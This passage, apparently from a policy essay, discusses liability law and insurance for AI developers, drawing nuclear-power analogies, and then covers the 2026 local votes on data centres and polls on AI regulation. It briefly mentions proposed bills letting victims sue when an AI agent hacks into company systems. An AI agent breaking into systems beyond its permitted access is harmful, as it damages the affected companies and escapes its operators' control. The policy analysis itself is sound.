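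A victim has to find out what the developer did, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm even if it was careful. Lawmakers have proposed strict liability and several weaker versions of it.

| Measure | What it does or would do |
|---|---|
| Rhode Island bill S 358 (2025) | Makes developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the model |
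| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Treats AI systems as products, so victims can sue over bad design or missing warnings |
| RISE Act (2025) | Shields developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if they publish technical documents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act (2026) | Let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking |
| EU Product Liability Directive (adopted 2024) | Makes companies strictly liable for defective software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026 |

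Only the European directive is law on a large scale. The Leadership Now Project, a group of American business leaders, has also called for AI liability rules.

The first difficulty is tracing the cause of the harm. The two 2026 hacking bills cover the easiest case, because when an agent breaks into a company's systems, the agent's developer usually has a record of every command. It would be much harder to show that a model's advice caused an epidemic if the attacker had also used textbooks, a laboratory and other people's help.

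A legal presumption can shift the burden of proof to the company, as the vaccine injury table does for some illnesses. The European Union planned a separate AI Liability Directive with such a presumption, but abandoned it in early 2025. The EU's Product Liability Directive has a narrower version. A court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to hand over evidence, or that the defect caused the harm if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The company can still rebut either presumption. But the directive compensates only individuals, so a business such as Hugging Face couldn't use it.

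Kierans and colleagues borrow another rule from nuclear power, where an operator remains liable for harm by third parties if its security was inadequate. The rule would work well for stolen model weights but poorly for published ones, because the developer released those deliberately and anyone may have changed them since.

Insurance for AI developers is hard to price because nobody can say how likely a very large claim is. If a developer wants $10 billion of cover, the expected cost is $100,000 a year if the yearly chance of a claim that size is one in 100,000, but $100 million if the chance is one in 100. In 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

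In 1957, when commercial reactors had almost no track record, private insurers offered $60 million of cover, with the government promising $500 million above it. The insurers managed this by keeping their own share small. Reddy, in an essay on what AI could learn from nuclear insurance, argues that insurers could price reactor risks because designs were stable and past incidents gave them data, but this is less true of those early years. AI insurers could also keep their share small, and compulsory cover of even $100 million would give someone outside an AI company a financial reason to inspect it.

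Reddy proposes that insurers assess the whole company, including its monitoring, safeguards and internal governance, rather than each model. This makes sense because a model may last only two months, and the approach would also cover accidents during testing, before there is any product. Nuclear insurers sent their own engineers into plants and gave the operators safety recommendations. AI insurers would need people with similar skills, who are scarce.

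Losses larger than any company's assets are the hardest problem. The Price-Anderson pool makes all reactor owners share a large claim, and Reddy wants something similar for AI, with the state covering damage beyond the pool. But the nuclear pool has 95 reactors, and an AI pool might have only six developers. If those six had to raise the same $15.5 billion, each would owe about $2.6 billion, which they could manage. For a $1 trillion disaster, each would owe $167 billion, more than all of Anthropic's cash. Reactor owners can also keep selling electricity after another owner's accident, while governments might respond to a disaster that emptied an AI pool by shutting down every member's models.

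The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging for such disasters before they happen, by adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a careless practice causes a minor accident with probability 0.01 a year and a $1 trillion catastrophe with probability 0.0001. To make the company face the full expected cost, a court would add

$$\frac{0.0001\times\$1\text{ trillion}}{0.01}=\$10\text{ billion}$$

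to the damages for each minor accident. The logic is sound, but the court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss, so a $10 million accident could hardly lead to a $10 billion award.

Liability could therefore help prevent break-ins and other harms small enough for companies to pay for. For the worst cases, Shavell's argument applies to AI as it does to reactors, and prevention has to come from rules that apply before harm occurs.

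### What voters can refuse

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts range up to about 46, and Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites at least 50 for the whole year. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half began as citizens' initiatives.

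Many of the measures were narrower than a ban. A common type in the Midwest capped power demand at 25 megawatts, and some limits last only 180 days. Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio did ban data centres, with 76 and 77 percent in favour (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). One measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected compulsory public hearings for large industrial projects.

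Local bans have had little effect on construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts more than 300 local bans but only three delayed projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts due by 2027. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Limits on new sites also make existing sites more valuable, which may help the companies that built first.

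That could change if whole states follow. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governor's election, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Anthropic's draft prospectus listed political resistance to American data centres as a business risk, as Business Standard's *Anthropic may spend $750 billion on computing costs as IPO plans advance* (2026) reports.

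These votes are weak evidence of what people think about AI models. Organisers heard mainly about electricity bills, and campaigners heard mainly about pollution. Polls about AI rules are more useful, though the answers depend partly on how the questions are worded.

| Poll | Question, paraphrased | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | Do you worry more that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |
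| Gallup, 2025 | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | Keep the rules 80%, go faster 9% |
| Heatmap, August 2026 | Do you support or oppose a data centre in your community? | Oppose 75% |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | How much did AI and data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | Crucial or major factor 56% |

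Gallup's question is the best of these for judging support for safety rules because it mentions that they could slow AI development. Gallup didn't specify how much slower development would be or whether other countries would slow down too, and support might fall if the question included those details. The NBC question combines AI with data centres, so its results can't be used to distinguish voters who fear superintelligence from those who are angry about their electricity bills.

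Consent to a data centre gives residents almost no say over the models inside it. A town can limit the building's size, noise and water use, and may secure some money. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centres need, but is still deciding what to do about the data centres it leases. But the town approves the building only once, whatever models a company later trains there. If the town refuses, the company can train the same model elsewhere, and the town faces the same risk from it.

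Eurajoki's position was different, because the waste its council accepted would stay there. A dangerous model could harm people anywhere, so at least a whole country's voters should have a say, and they have to get it through a legislature. William Lawrence, who was elected to the House from a Michigan district in November, campaigned mainly against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.
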